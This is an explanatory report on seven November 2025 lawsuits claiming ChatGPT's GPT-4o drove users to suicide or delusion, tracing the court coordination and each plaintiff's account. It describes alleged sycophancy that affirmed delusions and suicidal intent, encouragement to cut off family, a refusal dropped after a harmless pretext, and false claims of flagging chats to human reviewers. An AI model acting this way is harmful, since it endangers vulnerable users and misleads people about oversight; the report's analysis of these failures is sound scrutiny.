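# The seven lawsuits of November 2025 against OpenAI over suicides and delusions

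## Who sued OpenAI, and where the cases stand

On 6 November 2025, two American legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California state courts against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Families of people who died by suicide brought four of the suits, and people who say ChatGPT drew them into severe delusions brought the other three. The plaintiffs in all seven blame GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in the conversations at issue. OpenAI contests the claims and no jury has tested them, so the complaints' accounts of what ChatGPT did and what OpenAI knew are still allegations.

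### The seven suits

The lawyers filed three of the cases in San Francisco and four in Los Angeles. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), one of the two groups, announced the cases in a press release, which is the source for the details below.

| Plaintiff | Person harmed | Age | Home | Court | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedric Lacey, parent | Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Georgia | San Francisco | Death by suicide |
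| Karen Enneking, parent | Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida | San Francisco | Death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | Himself | 30 | Wisconsin | San Francisco | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
| Christopher and Alicia Shamblin, parents | Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas | Los Angeles | Death by suicide |
| Jennifer Fox, wife | Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Oregon | Los Angeles | Death by suicide |
| Hannah Madden | Herself | 32 | North Carolina | Los Angeles | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
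| Allan Brooks | Himself | 48 | Ontario, Canada | Los Angeles | Delusions |

Joshua Enneking was probably 26, the age given in the press release. Eight days after filing the lawsuits, the same lawyers petitioned to have a single judge handle them. Their petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), gives his age as 32 in one place and 26 in another.

None of the seven lived in California. The suits were filed there presumably because OpenAI has its principal place of business in San Francisco, as the Florida Attorney General notes in a later complaint against the company. Each suit names the same four defendants: OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI OpCo, LLC, OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Altman personally. The plaintiffs also expect to add "Doe" defendants, a placeholder for people whose names they hope to learn from OpenAI's records.

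In the four death cases, relatives bring a wrongful-death claim for their own loss and a survival action, which continues the case the dead person could have brought. Irwin, Madden and Brooks sue over their own injuries. All seven lawsuits rely on product liability, negligence and California's law on unfair business practices.

### GPT-4o, sycophancy, memory and "delusional disorder"

ChatGPT is the application that people type into, and a model is the trained system that produces its replies. OpenAI introduces new models from time to time, including GPT-4o, which it released on 13 May 2024. Zane Shamblin and Allan Brooks had both been using ChatGPT since 2023, and the lawyers emphasize a change in tone that they say followed GPT-4o's release. But the petition dates all of the harms to April 2025 or later.

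The plaintiffs object mainly to how GPT-4o responded to people who confided in it. Sycophancy is AI researchers' usual term for a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users, even when they are wrong or in danger. A sycophantic model will call a user's muddled theory brilliant, and it may respond with approval when a user voices a dark thought.

The plaintiffs also object to ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. They say the feature "stockpiled intimate personal details" and so helped make people psychologically dependent on the chatbot.

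The phrase "AI-related delusional disorder" sounds like a diagnosis but is not an established one. The lawyers use it for delusions that they attribute to chatbot use. Tech Justice Law Project's web page about the suits, *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases*, treats it as another name for what the press calls "AI psychosis". The label is disputed even in the page's own reading list, which includes a WIRED article titled "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis At All".

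The lawyers also apply the term "AI-related delusional disorder" very broadly. Their petition lists it among the harms in all seven cases. Yet for three of the four people who died, Lacey, Enneking and Shamblin, the press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center describes depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts, but no delusions. Of the four, only Ceccanti is described as having delusional beliefs. The term is therefore best read as a heading under which the lawyers have grouped their cases. The plaintiffs would have to prove with expert witnesses that each person had such a condition and that ChatGPT caused it.

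### The lawyers and the two cases they built on

The Social Media Victims Law Center is a Seattle law firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to sue social media companies over harm to young people's mental health. It applies product liability law to software. The Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, is a litigation and advocacy organisation led by Meetali Jain. The Lanier Law Firm joined them in the Shamblin case.

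The two groups first used this method in October 2024, when they sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters and companions. They sued on behalf of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide. The case went to a federal court in Florida and also named Google and Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). The lawyers call it the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

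In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She also kept Character.AI's two founders in the case, which Tech Justice Law said at the time could matter for founders of other companies. Six months later, Tech Justice Law's lawyers named Altman as a defendant in all seven lawsuits against OpenAI. Garcia's case produced no verdict that the new plaintiffs could cite, and Character.AI has since settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

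Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that it was the first suit of its kind against the company. The Tech Justice Law Project prepared the complaint with the law firm Edelson PC, drawing heavily on what it had learned from the Character.AI litigation. It then left the case, and Edelson alone now represents the Raines. By November, two teams of lawyers were suing OpenAI over the same model, and they disagreed on how to proceed.

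### Bringing the cases before one judge

California allows similar suits from different counties to go before a single judge in a "coordinated proceeding" if they share a significant question of fact or law. On 14 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project asked for one covering their own seven cases and the Raines' case.

Their argument was mostly about saving work. The eight cases had the same defendants and concerned the same version of the same product. The lawyers estimated that preparing them for trial would mean questioning at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath, and going through terabytes of records, none of which had begun. They also warned that several judges would give contradictory answers to legal questions with almost no precedent, since no product-liability case over a chatbot had reached trial. They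 said they were looking into dozens of further claims.

The people in these cases had very different conversations with ChatGPT and suffered very different harm. One was a 17-year-old who confided his depression to it, and another was a 48-year-old who thought he had discovered new mathematics. To argue that the cases could still be coordinated, the petition cited *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, a 1992 decision about 600 breast-implant cases. The trial judge there had refused coordination because the implants, warnings and injuries all differed, and the court of appeal rejected that reasoning. The eight ChatGPT cases were easier to coordinate, since they all concerned one version of one product, while the implant cases involved several manufacturers.

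*How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026) reported that California's Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, assigned a judge in December 2025 to consider the request. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court heard the parties on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition in a written order on 3 February. The order covers twelve cases, the original eight and four newer ones (First County Bank, DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), a report of the hearing, counted thirteen. The difference is probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which Murphy left out because he had no evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

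OpenAI filed a brief in favour of coordination. Two sets of plaintiffs, the Raines and First County Bank, opposed it. The bank's suit arises from a case in Connecticut in which a man killed his mother and himself. Murphy's order does not include their reasons. One may be that the Raines had sued ten weeks before anyone else, and coordination would hold them to the group's pace.

Murphy stayed, or paused, all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. During the stay, nobody could file motions about evidence or continue arguing over whether the complaints were legally sound, but the two sides still had to discuss evidence requests already under way. OpenAI's own motion for a stay was due to be heard on 19 February, and Murphy struck it from the calendar because the cases were already paused.

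### What coordination changes

Coordination mainly affects the long period before trial. One judge decides the legal objections that OpenAI raises against all the plaintiffs, and one court of appeal, the First Appellate District, reviews those decisions. The plaintiffs share their evidence-gathering, so an OpenAI engineer doesn't have to answer the same questions in a dozen separate sessions. The petition also suggested that coordination makes a general settlement easier to reach, because it gives both sides a single place to negotiate.

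Under coordination, each plaintiff keeps a separate case and still has to show that ChatGPT harmed one particular person, so there will be no single verdict. The judge can separate out a case that does not belong with the rest, and the petition cites *McGhan* for the point that coordinated cases need not be tried together, or even in the same court. In a class action, by contrast, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group and one judgment binds them all.

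The plaintiffs' cases affect one another mainly through rulings on shared points of law. For example, if the judge accepted OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product-liability law, every plaintiff's product claims would be at risk at once.

The arrangement also doesn't extend to federal court. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Seeborg reasoned that the state proceedings would not settle all the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI therefore has to defend itself in state and federal court at the same time.

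### The proceeding in December 2026

The coordinated cases, now called the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (JCCP 5431), are in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, before Judge Ethan P. Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes his latest reported order, from August 2026, which appointed four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. Schulman threatened to reshuffle them if they could not work together, a warning with some basis, since the two teams had already split over coordination. MLex also lists Microsoft as a defendant in the proceeding, though none of the seven suits of November 2025 had named it.

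The Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* (2026) reported that the same two groups, with another firm, filed a new suit in June 2026 over the death of a 24-year-old woman. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects the Habib case to join the coordinated proceeding. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 suits before Schulman. MLex's report confirms that Schulman is the judge. The figure of 33 comes only from the Focal, but it is plausible given the pace of new filings.

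The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but very similar complaints on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. Their cases are in their own state courts, outside Schulman's proceeding.

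The seven original plaintiffs are still waiting for a decision on whether their claims can proceed. Their lawyers predicted in November 2025 that OpenAI would answer every complaint with a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint is legally insufficient even if all the facts it alleges are true. Published coverage up to 1 December 2026 shows no ruling by Schulman on a demurrer, no settlement in any of the coordinated cases, and no trial date, though the court file may contain orders that reporters have not covered.

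## What the complaints say happened to the seven people

All seven accounts come from people who are suing OpenAI, and the evidence for them varies. Zane Shamblin's parents attached the transcript of his last conversation to their complaint, and CNN reporters read it and parts of his earlier chats. Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks quote their own chats at length in their complaints. For Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking, Joe Ceccanti and Hannah Madden, the details below come from summaries by the plaintiffs' lawyers, who quote only a few lines from each person's conversations.

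### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin started using ChatGPT in October 2023, while studying computer science at Texas A&M University. His parents describe the first months in their amended complaint, the Lanier Law Firm's *Christopher “Kirk” Shamblin and Alicia Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026). He mostly asked about coursework. When he once asked the chatbot how it was going, it answered that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he wrote that he struggled with overthinking and had been putting off finding a therapist, and ChatGPT encouraged him to see one.

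His parents date the change to late 2024. In the first example they quote of the new tone, ChatGPT answered a question about Halloween drinks in heavy slang on 31 October, more than five months after GPT-4o's release. By then it was also saving details about him for later conversations.

In August 2023, two months before he first used ChatGPT, Shamblin told his parents that he had considered suicide in high school. He became anxious and depressed in late 2024, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants that December. His parents assert that medication does not work against the kind of harm ChatGPT was causing him, but they cite no evidence. After he finished a master's degree in May 2025, he told his family that he was applying for jobs but admitted to ChatGPT that he had not applied for any. In July he wrote that he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day. These may have included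 apps other than ChatGPT, since his parents refer to "AI products like, and including, ChatGPT".

On 4 June 2025 he stopped answering his parents' calls. When he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT replied that he didn't owe anyone his presence. On 17 June his parents, who could see that his phone had not moved for days, asked the police to check on him. He phoned them while the officers were there, which was the last time they heard his voice. ChatGPT afterwards described the police visit as "violating". A few days later, it called his decision not to answer a call from his father a "power move".

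*‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*, a CNN report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, confirms from the logs that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to break off contact with his family. In at least one exception, on 4 July, it offered to help him write a short message to let them know he was alive. In several exchanges, ChatGPT approved of his ignoring a call or a text after he had already done so. The logs are therefore better evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his withdrawal than that ChatGPT started it.

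ChatGPT rarely gave Shamblin a crisis line. On 2 June he wrote that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. In a conversation of almost four hours, ChatGPT mentioned the suicide hotline twice, according to the Lanier Law Firm's complaint. Kuznia and colleagues found one of the mentions deep in a long message praising his openness. In early July, after he again wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT said it was letting a trained human take over. When he asked whether it could do that, it replied that it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became serious.

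On the night of 24 July, Shamblin wrote to ChatGPT for more than four and a half hours about his intention to end his life. CNN reporters read nearly 70 pages of the conversation and found that ChatGPT mostly affirmed what he wrote. It occasionally suggested that he could change his mind, and told him he would not be weak for staying alive. It first gave him a suicide hotline number after about four and a half hours.

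By his parents' count, he sent much the same final message eight times. ChatGPT encouraged him after the first two, replied to the next five with the automatic notice about a human taking over, and answered the last with affection and praise. One of the five notices included the hotline. He died early on 25 July. The family's lawyers told CNN that they do not know whether he called the hotline any of the times ChatGPT gave it to him.

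### Amaurie Lacey

Lacey, 17, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and everyday questions before he began telling it about his deepening depression and suicidal thoughts. The Social Media Victims Law Center quotes a reply in which ChatGPT offered to talk "about anything" and called itself "someone in your corner". According to Tech Justice Law's case summary, *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, he grew dependent on it over weeks and withdrew from other people and activities.

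On 1 June 2025 he opened four separate chats. In the last, which began at 4:18 p.m., he asked about a way of ending his life. His father's lawyers say ChatGPT hesitated at first but answered once he gave a harmless reason for asking. He then wrote something that made his real purpose clear. The lawyers say no alert followed and nobody at OpenAI intervened. He died that night, though Tech Justice Law gives the date as 2 June.

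The lawyers do not mention a crisis line in either summary, which leaves open whether ChatGPT ever gave Lacey a number to call. They do fault it for offering itself as company instead of encouraging him to confide in family or friends. Lacey had deleted most of his chats, so his family had few to read, and the missing ones could help either side.

### Joshua Enneking

The Social Media Victims Law Center says Enneking turned to ChatGPT to cope with anxiety, suicidal thoughts and a struggle over his gender identity. He confided in it for months. When he asked it to insult him, it produced a stream of abuse. His mother's lawyers say that in his last weeks ChatGPT gave him detailed practical information about the method he later used.

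The complaint says ChatGPT told Enneking it had human reviewers, and he asked what would make them report a chat. ChatGPT answered that "escalation to authorities is rare and usually only for imminent plans with specifics". Over several hours on 3 August 2025, he sent it that kind of detail. Nobody came to help, and he died the same day. His mother's lawyers argue that the messages were a cry for help and that he thought they would bring a rescuer.

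Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* makes the claim more strongly. It says that ChatGPT had told Enneking such details would lead to police intervention, and that no human review system existed. In the reply the lawyers quote, ChatGPT promised less, since it called escalation rare. In their press release, the lawyers also accuse OpenAI of having the technical ability to flag messages for human review and choosing not to activate it. Both statements can be true if OpenAI could have reviewed chats like Enneking's but had no such review running. Its internal records should show whether that was the case.

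Neither summary includes any reference to a crisis line, and the lawyers do not say that ChatGPT failed to offer one.

### Joe Ceccanti

In Astoria, Oregon, Ceccanti and his wife, Kate Fox, were trying to create a nature-based sanctuary for people in need. The Social Media Victims Law Center says he first used ChatGPT to help with the project. As his social circle shrank, he began to confide in ChatGPT. It started responding as a sentient being called "SEL", praised his theories about time and space as a "monumental achievement", and addressed him as "Brother Joseph".

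He lost his job at a shelter and was relieved to have more time for ChatGPT. His hygiene declined and his speech became hard to follow. When he told the chatbot that his wife thought he was being brainwashed, it replied that his concern for her was valid and accepted his explanation that she was frightened.

Fox begged him to stop, and he quit abruptly. He then had what the lawyers call withdrawal symptoms and a psychiatric break, and went into hospital. He improved for a while but went back to ChatGPT and gave up therapy. A friend helped him stop a second time. Soon afterwards he went for an evaluation at a behavioural health centre, which released him within hours. He later died by suicide.

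Unlike in the other three deaths, the lawyers describe no conversation in which he discussed suicide with ChatGPT. They also don't report that ChatGPT referred him to a crisis line, and there may have been no obvious moment for it to do so. He had apparently stopped using ChatGPT by the time he died, so Fox's claim depends on showing that his delusions outlasted the conversations that fed them. A jury would also hear about other possible causes, including the end of his therapy and the health centre's decision to release him. The lawyers mention no psychiatric history from before he used ChatGPT.

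### Jacob Irwin

Irwin, who is on the autism spectrum, had worked in cybersecurity for six years and had no psychiatric history. His amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc*, describes about two years of ordinary use, mainly for coding and research. A five-year relationship ended in December 2024, but he says his messages remained about work until the following spring. A note that ChatGPT later saved about him refers to "deep depression" after the breakup.

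In April 2025 Irwin began discussing quantum physics with ChatGPT. By 18 May he was telling his mother that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, which he called "ChronoDrive". ChatGPT told him that it was among the most robust theories of its kind and that it had survived every test. It also helped him plan a "Restoration Protocol" that would supposedly return his sick grandfather to health by 2035–2037. He sent 467 messages on 18 and 19 May, and 1,460 on 21 and 22 May, an average of about one every two minutes, day and night.

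His mother took him to an emergency room on 26 May, and he agreed to enter psychiatric care at the Mayo Clinic for mania and psychosis. He left within a day against medical advice. His family had to restrain him in the car on the way home, and he later endangered his mother during an argument. Doctors committed him involuntarily on 28 May. He returned to hospital in late June and again in late July, and finally went home on 26 August.

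Irwin says he spent a total of 63 days in hospital. The stays with dates in his complaint add up to at most 57 days, so either he left one out or the total is slightly wrong. He also lost his job and his home, and he expects to need new training and long-term therapy.

On 18 June a psychiatrist diagnosed Irwin with "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". This is an established diagnosis, unlike the lawyers' "AI-related delusional disorder". The doctor's note is the closest thing in the seven accounts to a medical opinion that ChatGPT caused the harm. But doctors use the term for episodes that last less than a month, and Irwin went back to hospital twice afterwards, so his later diagnosis could be different.

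Irwin's chats also show how the memory feature could revive a delusion. When he returned to ChatGPT on 26 July, after about two months away by his account, it greeted him as "you glorious maniac" and assured him they had succeeded. The complaint dates his return to hospital to 25 July, the day before this chat.

### Hannah Madden

Madden worked at a technology company in North Carolina and used ChatGPT for writing and translation. In 2025 she began asking it about spirituality. The Social Media Victims Law Center says ChatGPT responded in the voice of divine beings and told her that she was "a starseed, a light being, a cosmic traveler" whose original parents were celestial. Her lawyers add in Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human.

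Her losses were mainly financial. ChatGPT praised her for quitting her job. When she regretted it, ChatGPT told her that staying would have kept "dimming your light". It encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards. When she worried about debt, it answered, "You're building alignment."

Her family and friends eventually asked the police to check on her. ChatGPT told her she did not have to let the officers in and offered to imagine a "protective field" with her. Doctors later committed her involuntarily. She came out of psychiatric care deep in debt, estranged from her family, and facing bankruptcy and eviction. The lawyers' summaries do not give the length of her stay or the size of her debts. They describe her as self-sufficient before 2025 and mention no earlier illness.

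### Allan Brooks

Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and occasional complaints about life. In his amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, he says he had never shown signs of mental illness. His trouble began in May 2025, when he asked for a simple explanation of the number pi.

The conversation led to a theory that numbers can "emerge" over time rather than being fixed. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and called it revolutionary. It also suggested that he buy a subscription so that they could work together "almost like lab partners", and he did. It then told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments. With its help, he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies. When they did not reply, ChatGPT told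 him that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

Brooks kept doubting the discovery and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Each time, it assured him that the discovery was real. When he said his brother suspected he was manic, it replied that he was neither manic nor delusional. He spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. He forgot to eat, his work suffered, and he withdrew from his family.

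Brooks's delusion began to break when he described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. The episode had lasted about three weeks. Brooks reports no hospital stay, but he says the episode damaged his career, finances, reputation and relationships. On ChatGPT's advice, he had presented himself on LinkedIn as an independent security researcher.

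Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It claimed to have sent several "critical flags" to the company's safety staff for human review, but OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger such a review through the chatbot. Brooks also emailed the company. After several automated replies, a support agent wrote that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

Both Brooks and Irwin's mother got ChatGPT to list its failures, and the lawyers present these lists as admissions. The lists are weak evidence because a chatbot can produce a plausible confession without access to the reasons for its earlier answers. ChatGPT was also falsely claiming to have sent reports to OpenAI at around the same time. The support agent's email is stronger evidence because it came from a person speaking for the company.

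### What the accounts share, and where they differ

Most of the seven used ChatGPT for ordinary purposes before they confided in it. The Social Media Victims Law Center says all seven did, but by its own account Enneking turned to the chatbot because he was in distress. The worst events happened within a few months of each other. Brooks and Irwin became delusional in May 2025, and Lacey, Shamblin and Enneking died between 2 June and 3 August. Irwin and Brooks both point to changes that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025, but those changes cannot explain the slang and familiarity that Shamblin's parents trace back to October 2024.

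In five of the accounts, someone close to the user noticed a problem, and ChatGPT gave the user reasons to discount that person's concern. The lawyers' summaries of the other two cases, Lacey's and Enneking's, do not describe a relative or friend trying to intervene. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT misled three of the seven about whether a human would see their messages. It promised Shamblin that he would reach a trained person, told Enneking that the authorities would be contacted under a certain condition, and told Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI's staff. This may be the easiest pattern to prove, because a court can compare each statement with how OpenAI's systems worked at the time.

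Other similarities deserve less weight. The same lawyers chose all seven cases and had reason to choose people whose stories fitted one theory. They also reused text. The complaints for Shamblin, Irwin and Brooks share a passage about ChatGPT creating "the illusion of a confidant", with only the name changed. Brooks's complaint even refers to a "fatal injury" in California, though he is alive and lives in Canada. Dated chat messages are much stronger evidence than these general passages.

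Causation will probably be hardest to prove for the people who were already ill. Shamblin and Enneking both had suicidal thoughts before they confided in ChatGPT, and Lacey was depressed by the time he died, though the lawyers do not say when his depression began. For these three, the dispute is likely to be about whether ChatGPT made an existing danger worse and whether it should have done more to get them help. Irwin and Brooks report no earlier psychiatric illness, so they can argue that ChatGPT triggered a new one, although Irwin had recently been through a painful breakup.

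The seven people varied in age, and even more in how long they used ChatGPT. Lacey was the only minor. The two oldest, Ceccanti and Brooks, were both 48, and both came to believe they had made extraordinary discoveries. Brooks went from asking about pi to warning security agencies within weeks, while Shamblin used ChatGPT for 21 months and, by his parents' account, it did him no harm in the first year.

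## Why the plaintiffs call GPT-4o a defective product

The plaintiffs base their case on GPT-4o's design rather than on any single bad reply. They argue that OpenAI built the model in a way that made people dependent on it, and that California law treats such a design as a defect. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint, Brooks v. OpenAI* presents the argument most fully.

### Five features said to foster dependence

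In their petition for coordination, filed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers name five features: persistent memory, a human-like manner, sycophancy, prompts that prolong the conversation, and availability at any hour.

OpenAI turned the memory feature on by default and extended it in April 2025. The plaintiffs say the saved details helped ChatGPT target a person's weak points. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint, Irwin v. OpenAI* gives the clearest example. The note that ChatGPT saved about Irwin's depression also recorded his weight loss and his supposed invention. His lawyers say ChatGPT then mixed praise for his theory with encouragement about his body and his love life.

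The human-like manner consists of phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you". The plaintiffs say these phrases lead people to believe the program has care and judgement that it doesn't have, so they confide in it and trust its advice. ChatGPT could have used a plainer style, since it told Shamblin in 2023 that it was a computer program without feelings.

Sycophancy harms users by removing disagreement. Researchers quoted by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, describe a pattern they call a delusional spiral, in which a person puts forward a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model affirms it and sometimes helps build on it. The person keeps being reassured without hearing the objections that a friend or therapist would raise.

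The prompts are the questions and offers that often end a reply. When Brooks asked about pi, ChatGPT explained it and made a harmless offer to draw a diagram. The plaintiffs object to the effect over hundreds of exchanges, when each reply gives a tired or distressed person a reason to continue. Long conversations are also riskier because ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI deliberately favoured longer sessions over safety. Proving that would require evidence beyond the chat logs, possibly internal records of what OpenAI rewarded in training.

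Because ChatGPT is always available, a conversation ends only when the user stops. Irwin's lawyers say it answered every message he sent, even when he was writing day and night. Taken alone, constant availability is the weakest of the five features, because ChatGPT was just as available in 2023, when Shamblin and Brooks used it without apparent harm. The plaintiffs' theory depends on the program also remembering users' troubles, sounding as if it cares and agreeing with what they say.

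### The rushed launch

The plaintiffs also say OpenAI released GPT-4o before testing it properly. According to Brooks's complaint, the company had planned to launch the model later in 2024, but Altman moved the release to 13 May after learning that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May. The lawyers say this squeezed months of planned safety work into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for "red teaming", in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output.

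A Washington Post report from July 2024, reprinted by the Sun Journal, supports part of this. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations took a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough. OpenAI had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. The report does not mention Google's event or any decision by Altman to overrule staff.

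The tests OpenAI hurried were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. More time on them might have revealed nothing about lonely or delusional users. The Social Media Victims Law Center says OpenAI ignored internal warnings that GPT-4o was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", but the Post's sources complained about the schedule and the company's priorities, not sycophancy. William Saunders, an engineer and one of the critics Brooks's lawyers quote, left OpenAI in February 2024, three months before the launch.

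The lawyers make a better point about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. They cite the company's technical report on GPT-5, the model that followed, which suggests that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o by asking a single harmful question and scoring the answer. GPT-4o got a perfect score for self-harm instructions under that method. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations with several exchanges, which is much closer to how Shamblin or Enneking used ChatGPT.

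### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI itself provided some of the best evidence on sycophancy. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the updated model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

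The cause lay in training, where OpenAI has a model write answers, rates them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier explanation, reposted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

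Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its other tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The plaintiffs see this as evidence that sycophancy depends on choices OpenAI makes in training, and that the company could reverse a bad choice in about a day. But the update was fully in use for only a few days. The crises and deaths that the complaints date to May through August all came after OpenAI restored an earlier version that it described as "more balanced". The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the restored version was also dangerously sycophantic.

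OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025. The lawyers told the court that all the cases involve the same version of the product, but people who used GPT-4o in different months may have been talking to noticeably different models. The updates also make it harder to link the hurried tests of May 2024 to harm a year later.

### Adler's analysis of the Brooks transcript

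Brooks's chats provide some of the missing evidence from after the rollback. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full transcript of more than a million words and published his analysis in October 2025.

Adler ran part of the transcript through classifiers, automated tools that label each message for a particular trait. According to Futurism, OpenAI had developed these classifiers in research with MIT and made them public earlier that year. Brooks's lawyers reproduce Adler's results for one long conversation, with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT:

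| Trait | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

These figures are high, but they cover one conversation, and Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations. They also lack a baseline. If the same tools flagged half the messages in an ordinary chat, 83% would be less striking. The figures support Brooks's claim that ChatGPT kept agreeing with him after the rollback, but they don't show how common such conversations were.

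Adler also told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. This may matter more in court than his other conclusion. If he is right, OpenAI could have spotted conversations like Brooks's while they were happening.

### Two tests for a design defect

Strict product liability applies only if ChatGPT counts as a product. It appeals to the plaintiffs because they don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They do have to prove that the design was defective and that it was a substantial factor in the harm. California has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff can prove a defect under either.

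Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. A jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. Under California case law, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. That rule could help the plaintiffs a great deal, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about how its models work.

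The plaintiffs propose safer designs, including one that automatically ends conversations about self-harm. Under the consumer-expectations test, the Shamblins could argue that nobody expects a program sold as a study aid to discuss a user's suicide for more than four hours and mostly affirm it. Jurors could understand that without an engineer's help. OpenAI could reply that people have no settled expectations of such a new technology, and California courts reserve this test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience.

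Under the risk-benefit test, the danger is death, and many people are exposed to it. Brooks's lawyers cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure counts people at risk and doesn't measure how many ChatGPT harmed, but the danger is hard to call remote when so many are at risk.

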